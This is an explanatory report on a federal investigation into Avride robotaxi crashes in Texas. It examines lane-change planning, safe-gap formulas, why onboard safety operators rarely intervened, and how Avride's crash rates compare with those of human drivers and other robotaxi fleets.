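In its *Software Engineer* advertisement for the vehicle motion planning team, Avride asked for experience with "building and searching trajectory graphs", which are networks of short path segments that a computer can join in many combinations to compare possible paths. The company also wanted someone to develop paths for lane changes, overtaking and collision avoidance. In a separate advertisement on Built In, *Machine Learning Engineer, Motion Planning & Prediction*, it sought an engineer to train machine-learned planning models and deploy them in its vehicles. The two advertisements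 suggest a mix of conventional search and learned planning, but they describe what Avride wanted to build, and its cars may have been running different software last winter.

Published research gives one possible meaning for "high confidence". *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a planner trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. One network generates a set of candidate paths, another scores each path by how closely it resembles what a human would do, and the car follows the highest-scoring path. The score measures resemblance to human driving, not the chance of a collision. The highest-scoring path can also be a bad one if all the candidates are bad.

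Developers can guard against this by screening candidate paths for safety before scoring them. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a search to find a set of safe paths, then applies a learned score to select the most human-like. The safety check still relies on predictions, though, so if the software wrongly predicts that a van will fall back, a path into the van's lane can pass.

Finally, the ADS has to keep checking during the lane change and abandon it if the situation gets worse. Physics Today reports that automated vehicles' sensors typically update tens of times a second, but that the planned path updates only about once a second, partly to keep the driving smooth. Some planners are faster, and Avride's overview doesn't include a figure for its own. If this step failed, the car would continue a lane change that was reasonable when it began but no longer was.

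An Avride car did abandon a lane change in May 2026, in a crash that was not among the 16. It was moving left at a Dallas intersection when the car behind it also moved left and tried to overtake. The Avride car detected the other car and braked. The other car braked too, and a box truck hit it from behind, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15099* (2026). The Avride car avoided a collision, but it is much better to reject a bad gap before moving, because braking partway through the lane change left the drivers behind with less time to react.

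### A gap that depends on the other driver

A driving plan can look safe and still depend on a guess. In a hypothetical example, an automated car traveling at 20 mph is about to move into the left lane, which will take four seconds. Another car in that lane is 15 meters (about 50 feet) behind it and traveling at 30 mph.

The other car is closing at 10 mph, or about 4.5 meters per second. If neither car changes speed, the other car will close the gap in about 3.4 seconds, before the lane change is complete, so the automated car should wait.

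But the software may predict that the other driver will brake. Even gentle braking of 2 meters per second squared, about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, would remove the difference in speed in a little over two seconds. The other car would close only about 5 meters in that time, leaving a gap of 10. The outcome depends on how soon the driver begins to brake:

| When the other driver brakes | Smallest gap |
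|---|---|
| Immediately | About 10 meters |
| After one second | About 5.5 meters |
| After two seconds | About 1 meter |
| Never | None: the cars touch after about 3.4 seconds |

So the lane change is safe only if the prediction is right, including its timing. A driver who looks at a phone for two and a half seconds would hit the automated car unless someone braked harder or steered away.

Even if the software correctly estimates a 95% chance that the other driver will yield, one in 20 such lane changes would still need last-second action to avoid a crash. If the software is overconfident and the true chance is 80%, one in five would. A busy fleet could encounter gaps like this many times a day.

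A detection error could produce the same bad decision. If the software measured the other car's speed as 25 mph instead of 30, it would calculate a 6.7-second gap and accept it without needing anyone to yield. An outside observer couldn't tell this mistake from a bad prediction.

Rechecking helps only if it happens early. In a lane 3.5 meters wide, a car 1.9 meters wide has about 0.8 meters on each side. During a smooth four-second lane change, its side reaches the lane line after a little over one second. Until then, the car can easily return to the middle of its lane. A planner that updates once a second would have one good chance to do so, and the gap would shrink by 4.5 meters between updates.

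The automated car also has options that don't depend on the other driver. It could speed up to 30 mph before moving over, if the road ahead is clear. Or it could hold its speed and let the other car go by, which would take about six seconds.

### A formula for a safe gap

One way to limit the guesswork is to fix a minimum gap in advance. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). US regulators do not require developers to use it, and Avride has not said publicly that it does. One of the principles of RSS is that a driver may be given the right of way but should not take it. Its rule for two cars traveling in the same direction sets this minimum distance between them:

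d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is t, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car might brake as hard as B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

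When an automated car merges ahead of someone, it becomes the car in front. In the example above, the driver behind is traveling at 13.4 meters per second (v) and the automated car at 8.9 (u). Suppose the driver behind takes one second to respond, might accelerate at 2 meters per second squared during that second, and then brakes at 4, while the automated car could brake at 7. The minimum distance is about 38 meters. The actual gap is 15 meters, so the automated car should wait.

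The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. With the same formula and the same traffic, the minimum falls to about 14 meters, and the car may go, if the driver behind responds in half a second, does not accelerate and brakes as hard as the car in front can. Engineers still have to use judgment to choose the few numbers that go into a formula like this, and a regulator could ask to see those numbers.

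### The cost of too much caution

With the largest margins, Avride's cars could wait a very long time to change lanes in busy traffic. Under the more cautious assumptions, RSS calls for about 19 meters between two cars traveling at 20 mph. Drivers who follow one second behind the car ahead at that speed leave about 9 meters.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, has described this problem in its own cars. It told Tech Brew (2025) that a car that waits for an opening will "get stuck a lot more" if other vehicles take it, but a machine-learned system can learn to follow a line of vehicles that is already changing lanes, "blindly instead of waiting to do it". In a blog post, Motional argues that human drivers rely on intuition and experience that rule-based systems struggle to reproduce, and that rules become harder to debug as they interact.

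This argument has some merit. A robotaxi that stops behind every parked delivery van holds up the traffic behind it, and pulling out from a standstill is harder than merging at speed. Under the cautious assumptions above, a stationary car would need a gap of about 44 meters to pull out in front of traffic moving at 30 mph. Passengers also dislike being stuck, and Avride includes comfort and smooth interaction with traffic, as well as safety, among its planning software's aims.

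Still, a car that "blindly" follows a queue around an obstacle could hit a van alongside, so the manoeuvre is sensible only when the next driver has left room. The delay from waiting is often short, and six seconds spent letting a car pass is a minor annoyance compared with a collision. The argument for assertive driving is strongest in dense traffic where nobody leaves a gap, but even there it does not justify moving into a space that another vehicle occupies.

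### Assertiveness or competence?

ODI's phrase covers both: "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". NHTSA added that the cars' behavior "may also constitute traffic safety violations". (Texas law forbids drivers to leave a marked lane unless they can do so safely. Avride's technology overview promises that its cars never "break rules".)

In ordinary usage, competence is the ability to carry out a maneuver properly, and assertiveness is the willingness to take space that someone else might want. A car that lacks competence might change lanes into a van because its software never detected the van. An overly assertive car might detect the van, calculate that there is room only if the van slows down, and change lanes anyway. Video of the two crashes could look identical, which may be why ODI named both competence and assertiveness.

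The remedy depends on whether the software is too assertive or loses track of nearby vehicles. Engineers can reduce assertiveness by raising the minimum gap or by making the planner give less weight to making progress. A larger gap may not help if the software loses track of nearby vehicles, because it cannot keep its distance from a vehicle it has no record of.

The public evidence suggests that the failure in Avride's cars was more likely in prediction or planning than in detection, though this is an inference. The van, heavy truck and pickup were large and close by, in daylight and clear weather, and well within the range Avride advertises for its side lidars. The updates that Avride credits with fixing the problem added limits on sideways moves and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. That block would help little if the software could not detect the other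 vehicle.

That evidence has limits. Tracking software can lose or misplace a vehicle that the sensors registered, and engineers sometimes add a planning rule because it is the quickest way to contain a problem that began elsewhere. Avride's word "inaccurate" would also be an odd description of a maneuver that the car performed exactly as planned. It might refer to a mistaken estimate or to a car that did not follow its intended path.

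The three crashes may not all have the same cause. The truck and the February pickup were mostly ahead of the Avride car when it hit them, so the software may have predicted that they would clear the space sooner than they did. If it overestimated a vehicle's speed by 1 meter per second for two seconds, that vehicle's rear bumper would be 2 meters farther back than expected, which is enough for a collision at low speed. The van was already alongside the Avride car, so that crash looks more like a tracking failure, or a late move to get around the parked pickup, than a misjudged gap.

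Engineers can program an ADS to slow down or request help when its estimates are uncertain. These usual fallbacks may not have helped in any of the cases, because they would not have activated if Avride's software assigned high confidence to a bad maneuver.

The stated cause also does not show how unusual the scenarios were. *HMAD* (2025), a research paper on planning, notes that many failures occur in rare, "long-tail" situations such as blind junctions, sharp curves and turns across oncoming traffic. But pickups parked in city lanes and slow traffic on weekday afternoons are common. If Avride's "scenario-dependent" faults included these situations, the software had faults in everyday driving.

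*HMAD* also illustrates how a training goal could produce the behavior that worried ODI in the crashes where other drivers cut in. Its scoring system rewards paths that avoid "at-fault" collisions. A planner trained on that measure alone would have little reason to brake for a driver who runs a stop sign, since the other driver would be at fault. There is no public evidence that Avride used such a measure.

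### Lanes that are partly blocked

Driving past a dumpster or an open car door is a different problem. The software has to work out how far the object extends into the lane, and then whether the car fits through the remaining space. It doesn't have to predict anything, and nobody has to yield.

In the 3.5-meter lane used above, a car 1.9 meters wide has 1.6 meters to spare, not counting its mirrors. If an object sticks out 1 meter into the lane, the spare width falls to 0.6 meters, or 0.3 meters (about a foot) on each side. An error of that size in locating the object's edge can cause a scrape. If the object sticks out more than 1.6 meters, the car has to stop or enter the next lane, where it also faces the lane-change problem.

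Many driving systems simplify each vehicle to a rectangular box. A box drawn around the body of a parked pickup leaves out its open door, which can extend about a meter into the road. The planner could keep the correct distance from the box and still hit the door. This is one possible explanation for Avride's crash with the pickup door, but Avride has not published how its software represents open doors.

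It seems more likely that the software misjudged the object's extent or allowed too little clearance than that poor visibility was to blame. A pickup's front doors hinge at the front, so the broad inner side of an open door faces a car coming from behind. There was probably also enough time to react. The car that hit the dumpster was traveling at 17 mph. At that speed, a car takes more than six seconds to cover 50 meters, the range Avride gives for its side lidars, and hard braking would stop it within about 4 meters. Something may have hidden the dumpster until late, but Avride's account doesn't mention any obstruction.

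Of ODI's two terms, competence fits these crashes better, although a very small clearance could also be a deliberate setting that lets cars pass obstacles without stopping. Avride's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, a guide for Texas emergency services, rules out using the system on highways, in reversible lanes and in complex construction zones, but not on ordinary streets with parked vehicles or dumpsters, so these limits don't excuse the crashes.

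The same plan describes remote staff who can give the car "high-level path and obstacle guidance" but can't steer or brake it. Such guidance could help when a lane is partly blocked, but the car would have to slow down or stop long enough to receive it. Avride did not report that the car requested help in either crash.

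## Why did the human operators not prevent the crashes?

Among Avride's accounts of the 16 crashes, only the one about the tow truck mentions an operator acting. The Next Web wrote that the operator tried to intervene in only one crash, but the reports don't quite support that. The other 15 accounts are only a few sentences long and might omit an operator's last-moment attempt to take the wheel.

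The other fields in the reports, as Platform Aeronaut reproduces them, record what type of operator was on board and whether the ADS was engaged, but not whether the operator braked or steered. The "engaged" entry also covers the 30 seconds before a crash, so Avride marked the ADS as engaged in the tow truck crash even though the operator had braked.

Avride sometimes mentions interventions, so in most of the 15 accounts that don't mention one, the operator probably did nothing before the impact or acted too late to matter. Two other Dallas crashes from March, neither of them on ODI's list, happened after an operator took over. In one, an Avride car hesitated while turning left from a stop sign because an SUV was approaching. The operator stopped the car and backed into a Jeep that had begun to move forward behind it, according to NHTSA's *Report 31101-14203* (2026). In the other, an operator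 took over at a green light, turned left and clipped a temporary traffic sign at 13 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 31101-14652* (2026). Recordings of the pedals and steering wheel would be much better evidence of what the operators did in the 15 crashes.

The way ODI chose the crashes also lowers the number in which a human had taken over, because the ADS was driving in all 16, according to NHTSA.

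Avride stressed in a May statement that a trained operator was supervising during each crash, according to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*. But the company declined to explain why the operators did not intervene, according to *Uber partner Avride is under investigation for self-driving crashes* (2026). It gave a partial answer in its recall report three months later.

### One second to react

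In its recall report to NHTSA, Avride wrote that the unsafe sideways moves could come with so little warning that the operator had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". It added that this could happen whether or not the turn signal was on.

An operator can have less than a second to prevent a crash. Suppose an automated car is 1 meter from the vehicle beside it and starts moving sideways at 1 meter per second. They will touch after one second unless the operator steers away. If firm steering slows the drift by 3 meters per second every second, the car will still drift about 17 centimeters after the operator begins to steer back. That leaves the operator about 0.83 seconds to notice the problem and start turning the wheel.

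The average time that test drivers in California took to take control after a disengagement was also 0.83 seconds, according to *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016). An operator with exactly that reaction time would barely avoid the collision, and a slower one would not avoid it.

Most other estimates are longer. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (Green, 2000) reviewed studies of braking and estimated about 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects to brake, 1.25 seconds for an ordinary but unexpected signal such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of people taking over from automated driving and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those people were doing something else when an alarm prompted them to take over, so the figure is probably too long for a trained operator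 who is watching the road. But Avride's operators may have had no alarm. The recall report mentions no warning of a dangerous sideways move before July 2026, when Avride began to add one.

A real lane change starts gently, which gives the operator more time but makes the start harder to notice. If a car 1.9 meters wide moves smoothly between 3.5-meter lanes over four seconds, it will touch a similar car in the middle of the next lane after about 1.9 seconds. The operator might notice after 0.7 seconds, when the car has shifted about 25 centimeters, and would then have about a second to start steering back. This is close to the answer from the simpler example, so Avride's explanation is plausible for a sudden move at ordinary city speeds.

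The turn signal should help, because an operator who checks the next lane when it comes on can see a van there before the car starts to move over. But a car that is working properly may also signal with a van alongside and then wait for it to pass. The operator can't tell that the car isn't going to wait until the car begins to move over.

Avride's explanation is hard to reconcile with its safety plan. In its guide for Texas emergency services, Avride describes the operator's job as "continuous monitoring and immediate intervention", and states that neither its Dallas service nor its Austin testing is designed for use without an operator. An operator is little protection against a fault that can cause a collision before an attentive person can react.

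### The slower crashes

The explanation fits some of the three lane-change crashes better than others. A car can move sideways only by rolling forward at an angle, so at low speed its sideways movement is slow. The table assumes an angle of 10 degrees and hard braking at 0.7 g.

| What the Avride car hit | Avride car's speed | Time to move 1 meter sideways | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 20 mph | 0.6 seconds | 5.8 meters |
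| Heavy truck | 7 mph | 1.8 seconds | 0.7 meters |
| Pickup | 2 mph | 6.4 seconds | 6 centimeters |

The van crash fits this explanation best, but even there the operator had some warning, because the parked pickup was blocking the lane and the car would soon have to stop or move over. To use that warning, the operator would have had to watch the van and be ready to brake before the software had done anything wrong.

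Lack of time is a poor explanation for a crash at 2 mph. Even if the car turned at a sharp 30 degrees, it would take more than two seconds to move a meter sideways, and a touch of the brake would stop it almost at once. Avride's account could still be right if the gap was much smaller than a meter or the car had been going faster just before. The operator may also have seen the pickup, which was "mostly past", and expected it to clear in time. That would be a misjudgment, and probably an easy one to make in slow traffic.

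Avride has not explained why the operators didn't prevent the other 13 crashes. In the three rear-end crashes, the operator could see the vehicle ahead and its brake lights, but may still have had little time to react if the software was following too closely. With a gap of 1.5 meters, an operator who took 1.25 seconds to react would hit a pickup that stopped instantly, even from 3 mph. Braking doesn't always prevent a crash, as the tow truck crash shows. An operator could have prevented such a crash more reliably by intervening earlier to widen the gap, but a person who sees the car follow closely all day without trouble may stop noticing how small the gap is.

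The dumpster crash is the hardest to attribute to a lack of time to react. Unless something hid the dumpster, the operator had several seconds to see it in clear daylight.

The operator could have seen the dumpster without knowing that the car would hit it. The car scraped it with its right side, and a person in the left front seat can't easily judge a gap of a few centimeters on the far side of the car. The operator may also have been waiting for the car to ease left. If it normally did so two seconds before reaching an obstacle, the operator would have had less than two seconds to realize that it wasn't going to. An operator would have had the same difficulty with the open pickup door, which another car hit at 14 mph.

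An operator's time to react therefore starts when it becomes clear that the software is making a mistake, which may be long after the hazard appears. This also applies to the eight crashes in which another vehicle entered the Avride car's path. A driver who sees an SUV run a stop sign brakes immediately, but an operator may wait a moment to see whether the car will brake by itself, and by then it may be too late to avoid the crash.

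### Watching a system that is usually right

People naturally get into the habit of waiting for the software to act when it nearly always does. The 16 crashes involved 14 of about 200 cars over four months, so most operators were probably never in one. They may have had to correct smaller errors more frequently, but Avride has not published how often they did.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Supervising a car in city traffic is less monotonous, but the operator must also stay ready for something that hardly ever happens.

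Dixit and colleagues found that test drivers reacted more slowly as the number of autonomous miles driven increased, and suggested that growing trust was the reason. If so, operators could become slower to react as the software improves and, to some extent, as they gain experience.

Operators can also crash while watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes a test-track experiment in which people drove cars with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. This is the closest experimental parallel to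 the dumpster crash, although Avride's operators are trained for the job and should do better.

The best-known failure of this kind is Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018. The automated driving system was active and the operator had been at work for only about 19 minutes, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB concluded that the operator had been looking at a personal phone instead of the road, and also faulted Uber's oversight of its operators.

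Ordinary drivers also fail to intervene. NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) covers the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact. The board listed both the limitations of driver-monitoring systems and alcohol among the safety issues, so inattention caused by automation may not be the whole explanation.

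There is no public evidence that any Avride operator was distracted. But Avride has not said publicly how long its operators' shifts are, how often they take breaks or whether a camera checks that they are watching the road. ODI may find out, since it wrote that it would assess "operational contributing factors and safeguards already in place" as well as the software.

### Crashes with and without an operator

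NHTSA's national data give some idea of how often operators act before a crash. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), presented in February, contains the agency's analysis of the same 1,493 crashes that Wiacek used. The ADS had been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before each crash. Analysts read the company's account of each crash and noted the type of crash, what the car was doing, whether an operator was on board and whether the ADS was still driving at impact.

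The table gives the results for the 1,437 light-vehicle crashes as shares of each year's total. The last column combines two small groups of crashes in which the ADS was off at impact: those where the operator had switched it off intentionally, and the rest.

| Year | Crashes | No operator | Operator on board, ADS driving | Operator on board, ADS off (intentional + other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from July) | 65 | 5% | 57% | 28% + 11% |
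| 2022 | 148 | 14% | 66% | 13% + 8% |
| 2023 | 295 | 70% | 20% | 6% + 3% |
| 2024 | 495 | 84% | 10% | 4% + 2% |
| 2025 (to June) | 434 | 89% | 6% | 3% + 1% |

The growing share of crashes without an operator doesn't show that driverless cars are more dangerous. Companies were driving many more miles without operators by 2025, and the analysis doesn't adjust for mileage. Espeland said the analysis makes "no safety claims".

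These percentages imply that an operator was on board in about 400 of the crashes and had deliberately switched off the ADS before impact in about 90 of them, or just over a fifth. At that rate, one would expect three or four such cases among Avride's 16 crashes. There was only one reported intervention, but chance or ODI's focus on crashes in which the ADS was driving could explain the difference.

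A narrower comparison looks worse for Avride. When an automated car with an operator on board sideswiped a vehicle going the same way, the operator had intentionally taken over in eight of ten cases. NHTSA counted six crashes in which an automated car with an operator rear-ended the vehicle ahead, and the operator had taken over in all six. Across both types, operators had taken over in 14 of 16 crashes. Avride had six crashes of these types, and its reports mention an operator acting in one.

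Operators at other companies may have noticed trouble earlier, or their software may have given them more warning. But some of the 14 may have taken over first and then made a mistake, like the Avride operator who clipped the traffic sign. The numbers are also small, and ODI's selection affects this comparison too. The comparison is a reason for ODI to look closely at Avride's supervision, but not proof that Avride's operators were worse than others.

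### The crashes that operators prevented

All these figures leave out the operators' successes, which produce no crash reports. The software driving alone would therefore probably have crashed more often.

The size of this effect depends on how many potential crashes the operators prevented. If they prevented 50%, Avride's software would have had about 32 such crashes without them. If they prevented 90%, it would have had about 160. The effect can also make it hard to tell whether the software has changed over time. If operators go from preventing 90% of potential crashes to 80%, the number of reports will double even if the software stays the same.

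Operators are more likely to catch a mistake that develops slowly, so the mistakes that end in crashes tend to be sudden. Avride's crashes could therefore make it look as if operators usually had too little time to react, even if most of the software's errors gave them plenty.

The bias is limited because operators cause some crashes themselves. The software might have avoided the crashes involving the Jeep and the traffic sign if left alone. Operators also sometimes take over when there is no real danger, so counting every disengagement as a prevented crash would make the software look much worse than it is.

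One way to handle this is to simulate what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, as Waymo has done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 collisions and other contacts across about 6.1 million miles, mostly with operators. Only 18 actually happened and the other 29 came from the simulations, so a count of real crashes would have missed more than half of the total.

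The same exercise for Avride would need a log of every disengagement, with the reason for it, the software version and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Records of near misses would add the cases in which nobody took over and the cars missed each other by luck or because another driver reacted. For the 16 crashes, the most useful data would be the times at which the turn signal came on, the car began to move sideways and the operator first touched the brake or wheel, because these would directly test Avride's explanation.

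Avride has at least some of this information. Before the recall, it reviewed the crashes along with "relevant disengagement data and near-miss records", and it sent NHTSA a response with supporting information on August 7, 2026. The data, the response and NHTSA's request to Avride don't appear to be public, but the agency has published a similar request to Tesla. That letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks whether Tesla's driver assistance fails to alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond" when visibility is poor.

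If Avride tested in California, some data on its disengagements would be available. The state requires companies that test automated driving systems there to report each year how often their cars disengaged, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). The reports cover both technical failures and cases in which the driver had to take over for safety. The rule doesn't apply to driving in Dallas or Austin.

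Avride's Sergei Kirillov told Koetsier that the company was "approaching or even exceeding some human-driven safety metrics", but was not ready to disclose the figures until it had more data. All of Avride's driving on public roads has had an operator on board, so any road figures would measure the software and the operator together. To show how the software would perform alone, Avride would also have to publish how often its operators stepped in and what would have happened if they had not.

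## Does Avride crash more often than human drivers or other robotaxis?

Avride's cars almost certainly crash more often per mile than Waymo's. The comparison with human drivers is less clear, because the human rate ranges from about 3 to 65 crashes per million miles, depending on which crashes are counted. Avride has not published a crash rate, but its mileage totals and crash reports suggest about 50 crashes per million miles between December 2025 and March 2026, with a trained operator in every car.

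### Counting the miles and the crashes

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size, so the mileage figures here come from Avride. In early June 2026, the company reported a total of 1.3 million autonomous miles, including a million since January. If the million miles were spread evenly, Avride drove about 200,000 miles a month, or 600,000 from January through March.

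December is harder to estimate because Avride has said only that it drove a total of about 300,000 miles before 2026. If a third of those miles were driven in December, the four-month total is about 700,000. It could be as low as 500,000 if the cars drove less in winter than in spring, or as high as 900,000 if nearly all the pre-2026 miles were driven in December. It can't be much more than 1.3 million, which is all the miles Avride had driven by June.

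Avride also had more crashes than the 16 in the federal investigation. Public reports show at least 36 in those four months: 10 in December, 6 in January, 9 in February and 11 in March. The total could be higher because Platform Aeronaut lists only reports that it can match to cars on its own rosters.

In six of the 20 crashes that ODI left out, the Avride car was stationary. A pickup rear-ended one at an Austin traffic light, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14202*, and a car in Dallas reversed into another so gently that neither vehicle was damaged. In three more crashes, an operator had taken over from the software. Most of the rest involved another driver's mistake, such as a pickup running a red light in *Report 31101-14065*.

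Two of the 20 crashes were nearly identical. In both January and February, an Avride car was heading southwest in Dallas, in the right-hand of two left-turn lanes, when a car on its left went straight instead of turning, and hit it. *Report 31101-14069* and *Report 31101-14147* leave out the street names, so it isn't clear whether both crashes happened at the same intersection.

Avride's full crash count is the right one to compare with a human rate for all crashes, even though many of the crashes in that count were not Avride's fault. ODI picked the 16 crashes because of how the software drove, while a human rate also includes crashes in which a driver was hit from behind at a red light. Using only the 16 would make Avride look safer than it was.

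### How much could be luck?

Sixteen crashes is a rate of 16 per million miles if they occurred over one million miles, 8 if over two million, and 4 if over four million. The rate can therefore look alarming or ordinary depending on the mileage, which Avride has published only in round totals.

Chance adds more uncertainty. A fleet with a constant risk of crashing will still have good months and bad ones. If crashes happen independently of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the long-run average is λ crashes, the probability of seeing exactly k is:

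P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

For a count of 16 crashes, the 95% interval for the average, λ, is about 9 to 26. A fleet averaging 9 crashes would have 16 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and a fleet averaging 26 would have 16 or fewer about as rarely. For a count of 36, the interval is about 25 to 50.

The table turns both counts into crashes per million miles, with the 95% interval in parentheses.

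| Miles driven | 16 crashes | 36 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 million (best estimate) | 23 (13–37) | 51 (36–71) |
| 1 million | 16 (9–26) | 36 (25–50) |
| 1.3 million (upper limit) | 12 (7–20) | 28 (19–38) |
| 2 million | 8 (5–13) | 18 (13–25) |
| 4 million | 4 (2–6) | 9 (6–12) |

The last two rows are there only to show how much the mileage matters. Avride announced a total of two million miles in November 2026, but most of those miles came after March. Using that total would mean also counting the crashes after March, and there were eight in June alone.

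The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty about mileage and are calculated as if crashes were independent of each other. Avride's cars all run the same software, so a single fault can cause several crashes.

### Has the rate fallen?

Avride said in May that its rate of incidents per mile had "steadily declined", according to The Machine Record. It has not published the data behind this claim, which would have to include monthly mileage and crash counts.

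The public figures don't show whether Avride crashes more often than human drivers or other robotaxis. Avride had 10 crashes in December and had driven about 300,000 miles in total before the new year, so its December rate was at least 33 crashes per million miles. If it drove 100,000 of those miles in December, the rate would be 100. From January through March the rate was about 43, using the minimum of 26 crashes and 600,000 miles.

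For June, Platform Aeronaut lists eight crashes, five of them at 4 mph or less. Avride's mileage totals imply that it drove between 140,000 and 230,000 miles a month over the summer, depending on when it counted the two million miles it announced in November. That gives a June rate of 34 to 57 crashes per million miles. The rate may have fallen a lot since December or not at all, depending mostly on how far the cars drove in December.

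Eight crashes is also a very small number, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 16, so one month's reports aren't enough to tell a real halving of the risk from luck.

### Which human drivers?

There is no single human crash rate, because people don't report most of their small crashes. A robotaxi company with cameras on every car, by contrast, knows about nearly all of its own. Researchers have dealt with this difference in several ways.

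The most common method uses police records. Kusano and colleagues (2024), who work at Waymo, used them in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* to calculate that human drivers in the areas where Waymo operated had about 4.7 police-reported crashes and about 2.8 crashes with an injury per million miles.

In a study for NHTSA of the national cost of crashes, Blincoe and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are never reported to the police. Correcting the police-reported rate of 4.7 per million for 32% underreporting gives about 7, and correcting it for 60% gives about 12. The true rate should lie in between, since it includes both kinds of crash.

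Insurance claims are another way to estimate how often human drivers crash. *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.3 property damage liability claims per million miles for human drivers, based on data from the insurer Swiss Re. Liability claims are made against the driver who may have to pay, so they come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do. But they leave out some minor crashes, because many people don't file a claim for damage like a scratched bumper.

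The highest human rate comes from a study that tried to count every crash. Flannagan and colleagues (2023), at the University of Michigan, used data from ride-hail drivers in San Francisco whose cars recorded their movements. They estimated about 65 crashes per million miles, or about one every 15,000 miles, most of them minor. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, took part in the research and stood to benefit from a high estimate for human drivers.

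The next table sets each of these rates beside the Avride crashes that match it best, assuming 700,000 miles.

| Measure | Humans, per million miles | Closest Avride count | Avride, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with an injury | 2.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Property damage claims | 3.3 | 5 to 7 possible claims | 7 to 10 |
| Police-reported crashes | 4.7 | 6 crashes that ended in a tow | 9 |
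| Police-reported, corrected for missing crashes | 7 to 12 | About 33 with some damage | 47 |
| All crashes, including minor contact | 65 | 36 | 51 |

Avride looks better than human drivers on the first and last measures and worse on the three in the middle.

Avride's injury rate means very little because it is based on only one crash, in January, which sent a rider to the hospital. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 8 per million miles. Counting the withdrawn claim from the pickup-door crash would double the rate to 2.9, almost exactly the human figure.

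The possible claims are for damage to the van, the February pickup, the open door and two of the vehicles that Avride cars hit from behind. The higher count adds two collisions in which operators were reversing. Some of the owners may never have filed a claim, so Avride's actual claim rate could be close to that of human drivers.

Tows are an imperfect substitute for police reports, but the public data include them consistently. Four of the six crashes that led to a tow were on ODI's list. The others were the January hospital case and a January collision with a pickup that set off the Avride car's airbags, according to Platform Aeronaut. A rate of 9 tows per million miles is high, since human drivers have fewer than 5 police-reported crashes of all kinds over the same distance, and many of those don't need a tow. But with only six cases, the confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19 per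 million miles, which includes the human rate.

The fourth comparison is the worst for Avride, at four to seven times the human rate, but it is probably too harsh. Even a corrected human rate depends on people remembering a crash and thinking it worth mentioning, and a driver might not have noticed some of Avride's. Waymo has found that 43% of the collisions it reports to NHTSA changed its car's speed by less than 1 mph, and says it can't estimate a reliable human rate for contacts that light. If the same share of Avride's 36 crashes were that light, excluding them would leave about 21, or 29 per million miles, which is still more than twice the corrected human rate.

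The San Francisco figure is the closest match to Avride's in what it counts, and it also comes from drivers carrying passengers in a city. By that comparison, Avride's cars did about as well as human drivers. Avride's mileage is uncertain, so the difference between 51 and 65 is too small to mean much. San Francisco is also denser and hillier than Dallas, so a Dallas ride-hail driver might well crash less often.

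Kirillov's statement that Avride is approaching or exceeding "some human-driven safety metrics" could be true, depending on which metrics Avride chose. Kirillov also told Koetsier that the company had not had "anything major so far". That is fair by the standards of road safety, although a rider went to the hospital in January.

Avride's crash rates are also presumably lower because trained operators were ready to take the wheel, a backup that human drivers don't normally have.

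The absence of deaths also doesn't mean much yet. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. At that rate, two million miles of driving would result in about 0.025 deaths on average, so a fleet that had driven that far would probably have none whether it drove well or fairly badly. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

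### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo's latest safety analysis covers more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries because those miles were driven autonomously. The company did this analysis itself, but it publishes its data and methods, and Avride does not.

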